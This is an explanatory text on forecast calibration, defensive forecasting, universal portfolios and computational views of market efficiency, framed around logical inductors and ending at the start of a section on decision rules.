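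Some philosophers still hold that ideal rationality requires logical omniscience, even though real people fall short of it. Limit coherence suits this view quite well, because it describes a reasoner who approaches the ideal by thinking for longer. But the ideal determines little about statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute, since the theorems put only loose bounds on their limiting prices.

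The criterion does not meet every demand on a limited reasoner. In 1967 the statistician L. J. Savage asked for a theory of probability that takes the effort of thinking into account. A logical inductor does not choose what to think about, and Garrabrant and colleagues count this among the requirements it fails. They are unsure whether it gives sensible answers about impossible suppositions, such as what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, and whether it lets old evidence support a new theory. Astronomers had known about the drift in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's general relativity explained it, and physicists rightly took the drift as strong support for the theory. A perfect Bayesian would have taken that evidence into account for every possible theory from the start, so the evidence could not raise the probability of a newly invented one.

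## When a market's probabilities match observed frequencies

If a logical inductor prices a long list of claims about unpredictable digits at about 10 cents each, about a tenth of the claims turn out to be true. A forecaster is *calibrated* if statements given probability p turn out true about a fraction p of the time. Calibration is easy to check because it requires only the forecasts and the outcomes. One dry day can't prove a 70% forecast of rain wrong, but if it rains on only half of a thousand days with that forecast, the forecaster is poorly calibrated.

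### Measuring calibration

Let n(p) be the number of days on which a forecaster announced a probability of p for rain, and let m(p) be the number of those days on which it rained. The *calibration error* adds up the gaps between the two over all the values p that the forecaster used:

|m(p<sub>1</sub>) − p<sub>1</sub>n(p<sub>1</sub>)| + |m(p<sub>2</sub>) − p<sub>2</sub>n(p<sub>2</sub>)| + ...

The table shows 100 days of forecasts with a calibration error of 5, or 0.05 per day.

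| Forecast | Days | Rainy days implied | Actual rainy days | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 40% | 30 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 13 | 3 |

In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proposed calibration as a minimal requirement for any forecaster. *Universal Algorithm for Online Trading Based on the Method of Calibration* (V'yugin and Trunov, 2012) states his criterion for ranges of forecasts, such as 25% to 35%. If a rainy day counts as 1 and a dry day as 0, each day's error is the outcome minus the forecast. For every range, the sum of the errors on days with a forecast in that range, divided by the total number of days so far, should go to zero.

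Dawid also proved that a Bayesian forecaster is always certain of meeting the criterion. As *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) explains, every prior gives probability zero to the set of sequences on which its forecasts would be miscalibrated. This holds even if a critic can use any computable rule to pick which days to check. But the certainty comes from the prior, so the forecasts may still be miscalibrated for the actual weather.

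### An opponent who knows the forecast

In 1985 David Oakes and Dawid each proved that no deterministic forecasting method is calibrated on every sequence. The simplest counterexample is an opponent who makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast below 50% is then too low by more than 0.5, and every other forecast is too high by at least 0.5. Errors at the same forecast value have the same sign, so they don't cancel, and the calibration error after T days is at least T/2.

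A Bayesian with a uniform prior forecasts (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k rainy days out of n. The first forecast is 1/2, so the day is dry. The second is 1/3, so it rains. The third is 2/4, so the day is dry, and the fourth is 2/5, so it rains. After 100 days, the Bayesian has forecast exactly 50% on 50 days, all of them dry, and slightly less than 50% on the other 50, all of them rainy. The calibration error is about 51.

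The opponent doesn't have to hear the forecast, because anyone with a copy of a deterministic program can run it. The statement "I am true if and only if my price today is below 50 cents" creates the same problem for a market. According to *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, Mark Schervish showed in 1985 that there are uncountably many sequences on which every computable forecasting method fails, not just one targeted method.

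### Randomised forecasts

In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who picks each forecast at random can be calibrated against any opponent who must choose the day's weather before seeing that day's forecast. The opponent may know all past forecasts and even the probability of each forecast that might be picked today.

In *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, Foster and Hart (2021) explain such results by what they call forecast hedging, which means choosing today's forecast so that its error tends to offset past errors. Suppose forecasts must be whole percentages from 0% to 100%. For each value, the forecaster keeps a running total of outcomes minus forecasts, which is positive if that forecast has been too low. The total at 0% can't be negative, and the total at 100% can't be positive. So either some value has a total of exactly zero, and the forecaster announces it,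 or some value has a positive total and the next value up has a negative one.

Say the totals are +3 at 49% and −1 at 50%. The forecaster announces 49% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4. Rain would move the total at 49% further from zero or the total at 50% closer to zero. The first is a third as likely, but it changes the sum of the squared totals about three times as much, because the total at 49% is three times as far from zero. The two effects almost cancel on average, and the same is true for a dry day, so the errors can hardly build up whatever the opponent does.

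This method uses no information about the weather. Foster and Hart suggest calling it "backcasting" because it only repairs the past record. It also needs very little randomness, because the two possible forecasts are close together.

### Tests that vary smoothly with the forecast

The other solution keeps the forecasts deterministic and relaxes the test. Sham Kakade and Foster proposed this in 2004. Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, illustrate it with a forecaster who gives a 30.01% chance of rain on 200 days, of which 10 are rainy, and a 29.99% chance on another 100 days, of which 80 are rainy. The calibration error is very large. But the difference between the two forecasts has no practical importance, and it rains on exactly 30% of the 300 days.

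A smooth test gives each forecast p a weight f(p) between −1 and 1, and the weights of two forecasts may differ by no more than the forecasts do. The test's score is the sum of f(p)(y − p) over all days, where y is 1 if it rained that day and 0 if it didn't. The *smooth calibration error* is the highest score any smooth test can reach.

A deterministic forecaster can keep this error low against every opponent, even one who hears each forecast before choosing the weather. Against the opponent who makes it rain only when the forecast is below 50%, the forecaster can do this by saying 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days. It then rains only on even days. After 100 days the ordinary calibration error is 50.01, but the weights a smooth test gives the two forecasts can differ by at most 0.0002, so its score can't exceed about 0.005.

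Smooth calibration doesn't protect people who insist on a sharp rule. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is 50% or more could carry it on every dry day and leave it at home on every wet one. Foster and Hart answer that the two choices are about equally good when the forecast is near the threshold, so people lose little by switching gradually, for example by taking the umbrella half the time when the forecast is close to 50%. For people who do so, smooth calibration is as useful as ordinary calibration.

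### Defensive forecasting

A bettor can test a forecaster's calibration. Suppose that whenever the forecast is 30%, a bettor buys 0.02 shares in rain for each dollar it has. If it rains on 33% of 10,000 such days, the bettor turns $1 into about $260. If it rains on exactly 30% of them, the bettor ends with 66 cents. So if the bettor doesn't get rich, the 30% forecasts weren't much too low. A second bettor that sells shares tests whether the forecasts are too high, and similar pairs can test the other forecasts.

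Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, showed how to keep all these bettors from making a combined profit. Let S(p) be the total number of shares they would buy at a forecast of p, counting sales as negative. Their combined gain for the day is S(p)(y − p). If each bettor's order varies continuously with the forecast, so does S, and the forecaster can use the same rules that a logical inductor's market maker uses to price a single statement. It announces a forecast at which S(p) is zero, if there is one. Otherwise it announces 100% if S is always positive and 0% if S is always negative.

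These rules cover every case because a continuous function can't go from positive to negative without passing through zero. The bettors' combined money never grows, whatever the weather turns out to be, so a bettor that started with a hundredth of the money and never goes into debt can become at most 100 times as rich.

*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) credits the essential idea of this method to an earlier paper by Leonid Levin. Kakade and Foster later rediscovered the idea, as did a group around Takemura.

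When the bettors' stakes are very small, S(p) is the sum of all past errors (outcome minus forecast), with more weight on errors from forecasts close to p. Suppose forecasts of 40% have been too low by a total of 2, forecasts of 60% have been too high by a total of 1, and an error at distance d from p has weight e<sup>−(d/0.2)²</sup>. Then S is 1.63 at p = 40% and −0.26 at p = 60%. It is zero at 56.9%, so that is the next forecast.

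Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, survey what this method can do. Their algorithms first check the two endpoints and then, if necessary, find the zero by binary search, repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Their proof of the error bound is easiest to follow for a forecaster who cares only about the total error E, the sum of all y − p so far. A new forecast changes E² by

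2E(y − p) + (y − p)².

E is the running total of outcome minus forecast, where each outcome is 0 or 1. Each day, E² changes by 2E(outcome − forecast) + (outcome − forecast)². The forecaster says 100% if E is positive and 0% otherwise, so the first term is never positive. The second term is at most 1, so after T days E² is at most T, and E is between −√T and √T. The same argument with weighted errors keeps the smooth calibration error below a small multiple of √T. For 10,000 forecasts, √T is 100, or 0.01 per forecast.

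In this simple case, the forecaster repeats the previous day's weather. The sum of its forecasts differs from the number of rainy days by at most 1, which is better than the proven bound, but every forecast is either 0% or 100%. Defensive forecasting passes whichever tests the designer chooses, but weak tests can produce silly forecasts.

Vovk and colleagues also ran a version with tests for every region of forecasts. On 1,000 random bits, each with a 0.5 probability of being one, its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from the running frequency of ones. The next 1,000 bits were all zeros, and the forecasts fell fairly quickly. The 1,000 after that were all ones, and the forecasts rose but lingered around 0.5 on the way up. Against the opponent who makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50%, such forecasts must converge to 50%, where an observer who can measure them only to finite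 precision will not detect any fault.

A deterministic forecaster of this kind can also achieve ordinary calibration by rounding its forecasts at random. If it rounds to multiples of 5%, it would round 89% to 90% with probability 0.8 and to 85% with probability 0.2.

### How fast the error can shrink

Foster and Vohra's method has a calibration error of order T<sup>2/3</sup>. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T<sup>2/3−ε</sup>) Error Bound*, describes where this exponent comes from. A forecaster that uses only m evenly spaced values makes rounding errors of about 1/m per day, or T/m in total. There is also error from chance: if each value comes up T/m times, the number of rainy days at that value will be off by about √(T/m), which adds up to √(mT) over m values. Using more values reduces the rounding error but increases the error from chance. When m is about T<sup>1/3</sup>,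 both are about T<sup>2/3</sup>. For a million forecasts, this means about 100 values and an error of about 10,000, or 0.01 per forecast.

Nobody could improve on this exponent for more than two decades, until *Breaking the T<sup>2/3</sup> Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) did so by studying a board game. The game is played on a row of n empty cells, which stand for narrow ranges of forecasts. In each round, the first player points to an empty cell. The second player may remove any minus signs to the left of that cell and any plus signs to the right of it, and then puts a plus or a minus in the cell. The first player wants many signs left at the end, and the second wants few.

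Each sign represents an error that the forecaster has not yet corrected, and a plus means that forecasts have been too low. Suppose forecasts of 60% have been too low, and today's chance of rain is only 40%. If the forecaster announces 60% anyway, the expected new error offsets part of the old one, which is why the second player may remove plus signs to the right. Dagan and colleagues found a strategy for the second player that leaves at most about n<sup>1−ε</sup> signs after n rounds, for some ε above zero. This translates into a calibration error of order T<sup>2/3−ε/18</sup>, and part of the improvement comes from announcing probabilities that are wrong for the day in question.

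Their proof did not give a value for ε or a practical algorithm. In July 2026 Zhang gave a polynomial-time algorithm, but its running time grows roughly as T<sup>7/2</sup>, or about 10<sup>21</sup> steps for a million forecasts. In October 2026 Dai and Fishelson proved the first bound with an explicit exponent below 2/3, about 0.66294, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T<sup>2/3</sup>*.

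In the other direction, any forecaster predicting fair coin tosses has an error of at least order √T. Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant raised this lower bound to T<sup>0.528</sup> in 2021, and Dagan and colleagues raised it to T<sup>0.54389</sup> using an opponent who never looks at the forecasts. The best possible exponent is still unknown. The table ignores constant factors.

| | Order of the error | For a million forecasts |
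|---|---|---|
| Classical guarantee | T<sup>2/3</sup> | 10,000 |
| Best explicit guarantee | T<sup>0.66294</sup> | 9,500 |
| Error an opponent can force | T<sup>0.54389</sup> | 1,830 |
| Smooth calibration, best possible | T<sup>1/2</sup> | 1,000 |

The last row became certain only in November 2026, when *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) proved that no forecaster can do better than order √T on smooth calibration. Ji and Gu developed parts of the proof with the AI model GPT-6 Astra. Choosing the weather by coin toss is not enough to prove this bound, because after an unusual run of rain a forecaster can say slightly more than 50% for a while, which brings the total error back to zero with almost no penalty.

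Ji and Gu's opponent sets the chance of rain so that this correction creates a new calibration error. For 10,000 forecasts, the chance is 50% plus 0.75 points for each unit by which the number of rainy days so far exceeds the sum of the forecasts. If the excess is 20, the chance of rain is 65%, and the forecaster has to say more than 65% to bring the excess down on average. High forecasts then become systematically too high and low ones too low, and a smooth test detects this pattern. If the excess reaches √T/3, where T is the number of forecasts (here about 33), the opponent makes it rain every day from then on, so the excess can never shrink. When there is less rain than forecast, the opponent does the reverse.

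### Calibration in logical inductors

A logical inductor faces tests from every efficient trader, but the impossibility theorem does not apply to it because these tests are continuous. Garrabrant and colleagues prove three theorems about its calibration, all concerning the price on day n of the nth statement in a list. An efficient program can write out the list, and each statement in it is provable or disprovable.

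The first theorem, *recurring calibration*, concerns the statements priced within a given range, such as 75 to 85 cents. The range has blurred edges, so statements near an edge get less weight. With a blur of 1 cent, for example, a statement at 75.5 cents counts as half a statement. If the total weight is infinite and the fraction of true statements settles down, it settles between 75% and 85%. If the total weight is infinite but the fraction never settles, it still comes arbitrarily close to that range again and again.

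The second, *recurring unbiasedness*, replaces the price range with any selection rule of the kind that defines pseudorandom lists. The average of price minus truth value (1 if true, 0 if false) over the selected statements keeps returning to zero, and if it converges, it converges to zero. If the selected prices stayed too low on average, a trader could exploit them as it would underpriced claims about the digits of pi. But if the average swings between too low and too high, a trader can exploit it only if it can predict the swings.

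By the third theorem, *unbiasedness from feedback*, the swings disappear and the average error goes to zero if the selected statements are far enough apart that an efficient program can determine whether each one is true before the market has to price the next.

Garrabrant and colleagues use a sequence called *clusters* to show why the first two theorems can't be stronger. The sequence starts with one copy of the statement that digit number Ack(1, 1) of pi is even, followed by 10 copies of the same statement about digit number Ack(2, 2), 100 copies about digit number Ack(3, 3), and so on. Nobody can compute these digits in time, apart from the first few, so a sensible forecaster gives every later statement a probability of 50%. A logical inductor's prices also converge to 50 cents if the digits are as unpredictable as they seem.

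The record of such a forecaster looks terrible, even though the forecaster has not made a mistake. Each cluster is about nine times as large as all the earlier ones combined. If the clusters are alternately true and false, 100% of the statements are true after the first cluster, 9% after the second, 91% after the third and 9% after the fourth. The fraction passes through 50% during each swing, as recurring calibration requires, but at the end of every cluster the 50% forecasts appear to be off by about 40 points. The first seven clusters contain 1,111,111 statements but provide only seven separate pieces of evidence.

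A natural remedy is to score conditional probabilities, because a forecaster who learns that one statement in a cluster is true should be certain of the others. Garrabrant and colleagues reject this for their purposes because the first n − 1 statements can turn out in 2<sup>n−1</sup> ways, and small errors in the conditional probabilities could add up to a useless forecast for statement n. A critic can instead check one statement per cluster, but then has to wait a very long time for a meaningful sample.

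These theorems are weaker than the bounds for ordinary forecasters because they don't limit how long the prices take to become calibrated, but stronger because they cover every efficient selection rule at once.

### What calibration leaves out

The main benefit of calibration is that people can use a forecast without studying the forecaster. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose old forecasting model was not calibrated. The team that ordered stock had learned to buy more than the model suggested. When the company switched to a more accurate and calibrated model, it lost money until the team adjusted. If both models had been calibrated, the better one would have helped immediately.

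But a calibrated forecast can contain very little information. In an example from Dagan and colleagues, it rains every day in the first half of a period and never in the second. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain each day in the first half and 0% in the second, while another always gives 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first is useful, because the second just repeats the *base rate*, the overall frequency of rain.

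Scoring rules do distinguish the two forecasters. The first has no log loss, and the second has a log loss of 0.693 per day. By the regret bound, if the first forecaster starts with a thousandth of the money in a market of Kelly bettors, the price can't stay at 50 cents for ten days.

Forecasters can also manipulate their calibration. Suppose a forecaster gave 80% to 100 statements, and only 70 were true. If it then gives 80% to 50 statements it knows are true, its record becomes 120 out of 150, which is exactly 80%. A logical inductor can't do this forever if an efficient rule can pick out the easy statements, because the prices of those statements would be persistently too low. Perdomo and Recht describe a cruder trick for a forecaster who must name an upper limit that holds 90% of the time. The forecaster names the highest possible value nine times out of ten and the lowest possible value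 otherwise, without looking at any data.

Because calibration is easy to achieve, a good calibration record is only modest evidence of skill. By June 2019, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight had made 107,962 forecasts of about 10%, and 9% of those events happened. Foster and Hart say such results should not surprise us, though they don't suggest that these forecasters deliberately balance their errors.

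Calibration is an average over the whole record. If half of a clinic's patients have a 10% risk and the others have a 50% risk, a forecast of 30% for everyone is calibrated but wrong for every patient. For this reason, *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) calls calibration alone a weak guarantee. Multicalibration is stricter because it requires calibration within each of many groups. The clinic's forecast would fail this test if the groups included the two kinds of patient.

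Good calibration across a group doesn't show that the probability for each individual is right, because each individual has only one outcome, and a single outcome is compatible with almost any probability. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) proves that no test on a finite set of data can verify that a deterministic forecaster is calibrated for individual cases, unless the standard is too loose to mean anything. A price of 30 cents from a market with an excellent record may therefore still be badly wrong about a particular statement, which matters most when a rare error would do great harm.

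## Trading strategies that compete with whole classes of rules

In the markets described so far, an algorithm sets prices that no trader on its list can exploit. An ordinary investor has the opposite problem of choosing trades at prices other people set. No strategy makes money on every possible sequence of prices, but some are guaranteed to do almost as well as the best rule in a large class, even though nobody knows in advance which rule that will be.

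### Cover's universal portfolio

The simplest class consists of the rules "buy one stock and keep it". An investor who splits $1 equally among ten stocks and never trades again ends up with at least a tenth of what $1 in the best stock would have become. *Cover's universal portfolio, stochastic portfolio theory and the numeraire portfolio* (2016) presents this as the first step towards a method that Thomas Cover published in 1991. Cover's method competes with every *constant mix*, a rule that keeps a fixed fraction of its wealth in each asset, so it must trade every day.

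A constant mix can do far better than any single stock. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives an example in which stock A doubles on odd days and halves on even days, while stock B does the reverse. Someone who holds either stock for two days is back where they started. A half-and-half mix gains 25% every day, because 50 cents of each dollar becomes $1 and the other 50 cents becomes 25 cents. After 20 days, it has turned $1 into $86.74.

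The *universal portfolio* divides its starting money evenly over all the constant mixes, from 0% to 100% in stock A, and lets each part compound. The investor needs only one account. *An Introduction To Regret Minimization In Algorithmic Trading* (2021) explains that each day's holding is the average of all the mixes, weighted by how much money each has built up so far, much as the price in a Kelly market is a wealth-weighted average of beliefs. In the example, the portfolio starts half in A. Mixes with more of A do better on the first day, so on the second day it holds 60% in A, which is a mistake. After two days it has $1.375, compared with $1.5625 for the best mix. After 20 days it has about $39.

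With two assets, the universal portfolio ends with at least 1/(T + 1) of the best mix's wealth after T days, whatever the prices do. The wealth of a mix with a fraction b in A is a sum with one term for each way of picking one asset per day. A term that picks A on k days contains the factor b<sup>k</sup>(1 − b)<sup>T−k</sup>, and the rest of the term depends only on the prices. If N is the number of ways to choose k days out of T, this factor is at most 1/N, because a coin that lands heads with probability b produces each of the N sequences with k heads with that probability, and the N probabilities can't add up to more than 1. In the universal portfolio's wealth, the factor is replaced by its average over all b, which is 1/(N(T + 1)), so every term is at least 1/(T + 1) of the same term for the best mix.

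In 1996 Cover and Erik Ordentlich improved the bound by giving more of the starting money to mixes near 0% and 100%, a weighting that *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests* (2025) describes. The logarithm of wealth then falls short of the best mix's by at most ½ ln(π(T + 1)) (*Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, 2026). Over 20 days, this guarantees about an eighth of the best mix's wealth, up from a twenty-first. With three assets, the guaranteed fraction is 1/(2T + 1) (*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, 2026), or a forty-first over the same 20 days.

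The shortfall in the daily growth rate goes to zero, which is why Cover called the portfolio universal. But over 5,000 trading days, or about 20 years, the portfolio is guaranteed only 1/125 of the best mix's wealth, so the investor is sure to keep the original dollar only if some constant mix grew at least 125-fold. The basic result also assumes that trading is free and doesn't move prices. Avrim Blum and Adam Kalai later extended it to markets with transaction costs.

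### Buying and selling on calibrated forecasts

V'yugin and Trunov design a trading strategy to compete with rules that respond to news, which a constant mix ignores. It trades a single stock whose prices are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Before each round, the trader sees a signal, a number that can encode past prices or any other information. A *stationary* rule is a fixed function that converts the signal into a number of shares to hold for that round, with negative numbers for short sales.

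The strategy uses defensive forecasting and random rounding to make a calibrated forecast of the next price. It also randomly rounds the last price. In each trading round, it buys one share if the rounded forecast is above the rounded last price and sells one share short otherwise.

The proof compares what the strategy earns with what its forecasts imply. Suppose the last price is 0.50 and the forecast is 0.52. If the forecast is right on average, buying one share earns 0.02, and no rival limited to one share can expect more. Calibration ensures that the forecasts are right on average over the rounds in which the strategy buys and over those in which it sells. The algorithm also keeps forecast errors weighted by a rival's holdings from building up, so the rival can't consistently earn more than the forecasts imply. In the long run, the strategy's average gain per round is therefore at least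 as large as the rival's.

This argument covers stationary rules from a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, a family of functions that each have a norm measuring their complexity. In one such space, the norm is the square root of the integral of the function's squared value plus its squared slope, so a rule that reacts sharply to small changes in the signal has a large norm and a weaker guarantee. Because functions from this space can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, V'yugin and Trunov can extend the long-run result to all continuous stationary rules, though without a bound on how long the result takes to hold.

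For rules in the space itself, the regret after n rounds is of order n<sup>3/4+ε</sup> for any ε above zero. The exponent comes from the same trade-off between rounding and chance as in ordinary calibration, but it is 3/4 instead of 2/3 because the strategy has to be calibrated for every combination of a rounded forecast and a rounded price. The constant is at least 30, even for a version that only buys. For 100,000 rounds, the bound on regret is therefore more than 168,000, while a trader with one share could never gain more than 100,000, so the theorem is informative only for much longer runs.

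Continuity matters here, as it does for a logical inductor. V'yugin and Trunov describe a stock that falls whenever their strategy is more likely than not to buy, and rises otherwise. A rival that sees this probability and switches abruptly at one half is always right. But the price steps in their example halve every round, so the rival's total gain is only half a unit and both traders' average gains go to zero. If the rival's signal is also rounded at random, the guarantee holds again, with regret of order n<sup>4/5</sup>.

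### The tests on stock data

V'yugin and Trunov ran the strategy on minute-by-minute prices of 11 US and 6 Russian stocks from March 2010 to March 2011, about 100,000 minutes per stock, and on one simulated random walk. When it traded a fixed five shares at a time and only bought, it earned more than buying and holding on all 17 real stocks. In a second, more realistic test, it never staked more than its starting capital. It made a profit on every real stock before costs, but trailed buying and holding on three of them. The table shows percentage returns from the second test for four of the series.

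| | Buy and hold | Strategy, no fee | Strategy, 0.01% fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOOG | 10.3 | 46.5 | −80.6 |
| FSLR | 40.2 | 21.0 | −80.0 |
| SIBN | −6.5 | 600.6 | 249.9 |
| Simulated random walk | 6.9 | 3.6 | −80.9 |

With a fee of one hundredth of a percent, the strategy lost between 77% and 83% of its capital on 14 of the 17 real stocks. It typically held a stock for about 22% of the minutes, about a minute and a half at a time, which works out to roughly 15,000 purchases in the year. At that rate, the fee alone would consume about 78% of the capital. V'yugin and Trunov acknowledge that such frequent trading rules out practical use when there are transaction costs.

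They nevertheless call the results strong evidence that this kind of trading can beat the market if costs are ignored. That seems too generous, because they report only one run per stock of a randomised strategy, over a single year. The last recorded price of a thinly traded share also tends to bounce between what buyers offer and what sellers ask. This pattern is easy to forecast, but nobody can trade on it at the recorded prices, and it may explain some of the largest gains.

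An earlier version of the strategy, in Trunov and V'yugin's *Calibration with Changing Checking Rules and Its Application to Short-Term Trading* (2011), buys only if the forecast exceeds the last price by some threshold. If these purchases keep making up a positive fraction of all rounds, they earn at least the threshold on average. A threshold above the fee would then make trading worthwhile, but only if forecasts exceeded the last price by that much often enough.

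### Markets that are efficient for some traders

The *efficient market hypothesis* holds that prices reflect all available information, so nobody can profit from information that everyone has. Its weak form concerns only past prices. Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2009), in *A Computational View of Market Efficiency*, argue that the claim is incomplete until it specifies the traders' resources. They call a market efficient with respect to a given limit on time or memory if no strategy within that limit can profit. The logical induction criterion has the same form, with polynomial time as the limit.

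Their model measures memory by the number of past price moves a trader can see. Suppose each move is up (+1) or down (−1), and the moves come in blocks of four. The first three are coin tosses, and the fourth is the product of those three. To a trader who remembers two moves, every move looks like a coin toss. A trader who remembers three can multiply them and bet on the result. This trader is always right about the fourth move and breaks even on average on the others, so its average net gain is one bet per block. For any memory length, the same construction gives a market that looks random to a trader with that memory but is predictable to one who remembers one more move.

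Hasanhodzic and colleagues then let trades affect prices. A correct bet shrinks the price move, and a wrong bet enlarges it. In the repeating pattern −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 2, a trader that remembers only the last two moves does best to bet on a fall after seeing −1 and then 1, which is right two times out of three. The third time, the price would have risen by 2, but the trader's sale makes it rise by 3. Repeated trading of this kind can produce a bubble even though the trader is doing the best it can with its memory.

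Traders with short memories can also create opportunities for others. In one market, a long-memory trader can win 2 bets per cycle, or 4 if a short-memory trader has traded there first. The original pattern has two halves that look alike to both traders. The short-memory trader changes prices in only one half, so the long-memory trader can then tell them apart. The model leaves out how the price is set and has traders enter one after another, so it shows that such effects are possible but not how large they are in real markets.

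Weinberger (2026), in *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, ranks traders by the type of machine they can run instead of by memory alone. Here too, a message that looks random to a weaker machine can be fully intelligible to a stronger one.

### Maymin's argument about P and NP

*Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP* (Maymin, 2010) makes a much bolder claim in its title. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions it can check in polynomial time. If Maymin is right, either most computer scientists are wrong to believe that some problems in NP are not in P, or most finance professors in a survey that Maymin cites were wrong to believe that the US stock market is weakly efficient.

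Maymin treats finding a profitable strategy as a search problem, and admits that the search is easy for a single stock. A computer can list each recent pattern of ups and downs, check whether the price usually rose afterwards, and buy after the patterns where it did. Maymin therefore adds more stocks and a fixed budget. Each combination of a stock and a pattern has a cost (the stock's price) and a value (the return that followed), and the investor must choose a set that fits the budget and earns more than some target. This is the *knapsack problem* of choosing which items to pack when each has a weight and a value. It is NP-complete, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

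For the other direction, Maymin proposes using an efficient market to solve logic puzzles. To encode the clause "a or b or not c", an investor places an order to buy stock A, buy stock B or sell stock C, where filling one part cancels the rest. Each clause in the puzzle becomes one such order. Maymin argues that if some assignment of true and false satisfies all the clauses, an efficient market should fill all the orders at a profit.

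Neither half establishes the equivalence. If prices move by fair coin tosses, no strategy based on past prices has a positive expected profit, so the market is weakly efficient whether or not P equals NP. The difficulty of finding a profitable strategy matters only if one exists. The knapsack problem is also a poor measure of that difficulty, because fast methods can get as close as desired to the best value, and an investor who finds 99% of the available profit has shown that the market is inefficient. Exact solutions are often practical too. *Asset Pricing under Computational Complexity* (Bossaerts, Bowman and colleagues, 2018) notes that dynamic programming takes time polynomial in the number of items, though its memory use can grow exponentially. With prices in whole cents and an ordinary budget, the memory needed is manageable.

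Maymin also needs the patterns to get longer as the data grow, say to a twentieth of the data's length. With 1,000 days of prices, the patterns would be 50 days long. About 10<sup>15</sup> such patterns are possible, but the data contain only about 950 examples, so almost every pattern that occurs will occur only once. A strategy that fits such data is almost no help in predicting future prices, however quickly a computer finds it.

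The logic-puzzle scheme requires a type of order that did not exist across different stocks. Even if such orders had existed, the market could fill one by selling stock A to the investor and another by buying it back, which would make the same variable both true and false. The argument also assumes that the market finds every profitable way to fill the orders, which already grants the market the computing power that the argument is supposed to derive.

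Maymin also has little data. A momentum strategy, which buys recent winners and sells recent losers, returned −6.56% for 1927–1940, 3.65% for 1941–1965 and 5.10% for 1965–1989, while the stock database grew about fourteenfold. The rising returns fit the prediction that more data leave more patterns undiscovered, but they are only three numbers from very different periods, and Maymin presents them as an illustration.

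A sequel, Maymin's *Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* (2026), argues that firms can't sustain secret price agreements if detecting cheating is too hard, and concludes that no market can be both efficient and competitive. That conclusion depends on the 2010 result and so has the same gaps. It also requires more than P ≠ NP, because the cases that arise in real markets must be among the hard ones.

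Laboratory evidence supports a more modest claim, that hard calculations make prices worse. Bossaerts and colleagues gave participants knapsack problems with 10 or 12 items and let them trade a share in each item, which paid $1 if the item belonged to the best solution. Everyone had all the information, so the only uncertainty was about the result of a calculation, as with the digits of pi. The solution implied by prices was worse than the average trader's own. Prices were worse for problems that were computationally harder, but not for those that merely had more possible solutions. Participants with better solutions earned more, and some improved theirs by watching trading in low-priced shares. An earlier experiment, reported in *Executing Complex Cognitive Tasks* (Meloso, Bossaerts and Copic, 2006), found prices informative but noisy. The participants were people, however, and a computer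 could check all 4,096 subsets of 12 items almost instantly.

### Probability and finance as a game

Shafer and Vovk's game-theoretic framework starts from the assumption that nobody will beat the prices. The *upper probability* of an event is the smallest starting capital from which a strategy that never goes into debt can be sure of having $1 if the event happens. If such a strategy turns 1 cent into $1 whenever the event happens, the event's upper probability is at most 1%. To connect upper probabilities with the world, Shafer and Vovk hypothesize that a strategy chosen in advance, which never risks more than its starting capital, will not multiply that capital by a large factor.

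Under this hypothesis, bettors like those who test a forecaster's calibration can't grow rich without limit, so if the market prices a bet on heads at 50 cents, the coin has to land heads about half the time in the long run. Classical theorems such as the law of large numbers become statements about what a bettor could earn if the outcomes violated them.

In finance, the corresponding hypothesis is that no strategy will outgrow a market index by a large factor. Vovk used it to derive how much the index should earn above the interest rate. Suppose this extra return is m a year and the variance of returns is v. A constant mix with a fraction f in the index and the rest in cash then has a growth rate of about fm − f²v/2 above the interest rate, which is highest at f = m/v. If m/v were not 1, the mix with f = m/v would eventually outgrow the index by any factor. So m must equal v, and an index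 whose returns have a standard deviation of 20% a year should earn about 4% above the interest rate.

The same calculation shows that the hypothesis can be weak over a human lifetime. If the extra return were 6%, the best mix would outgrow the index by only half a percentage point a year, and would take about 600 years to be worth 20 times as much as the same money in the index. The framework also gives precise probabilities only where there are enough priced bets to determine them. With few, the upper probabilities of an event and of its opposite can add up to much more than 1.

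The hypothesis applies to a strategy named in advance, because among a million gamblers some will multiply their money a thousandfold by luck. With a universal portfolio, there is no need to pick one rule to test. If the portfolio has multiplied its capital by at most 10 after T days, then by Cover and Ordentlich's bound no constant mix of the two assets has multiplied its capital by more than 10√(π(T + 1)).

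The claim that no strategy will make a trader rich is a theorem for a logical inductor, because its market maker chooses prices that make it true. Nobody chooses stock prices with that aim, so for a stock market the claim is a hypothesis that a successful trader could refute.

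## Choosing actions by auction among decision rules

An agent with good prices still needs a method for choosing actions. Even with a logical inductor's prices, an agent can take the worse action forever if it uses the obvious method, which is to calculate the expected reward of each available action from the market's conditional prices and take the action with the highest.

### Bets on actions that the agent never takes

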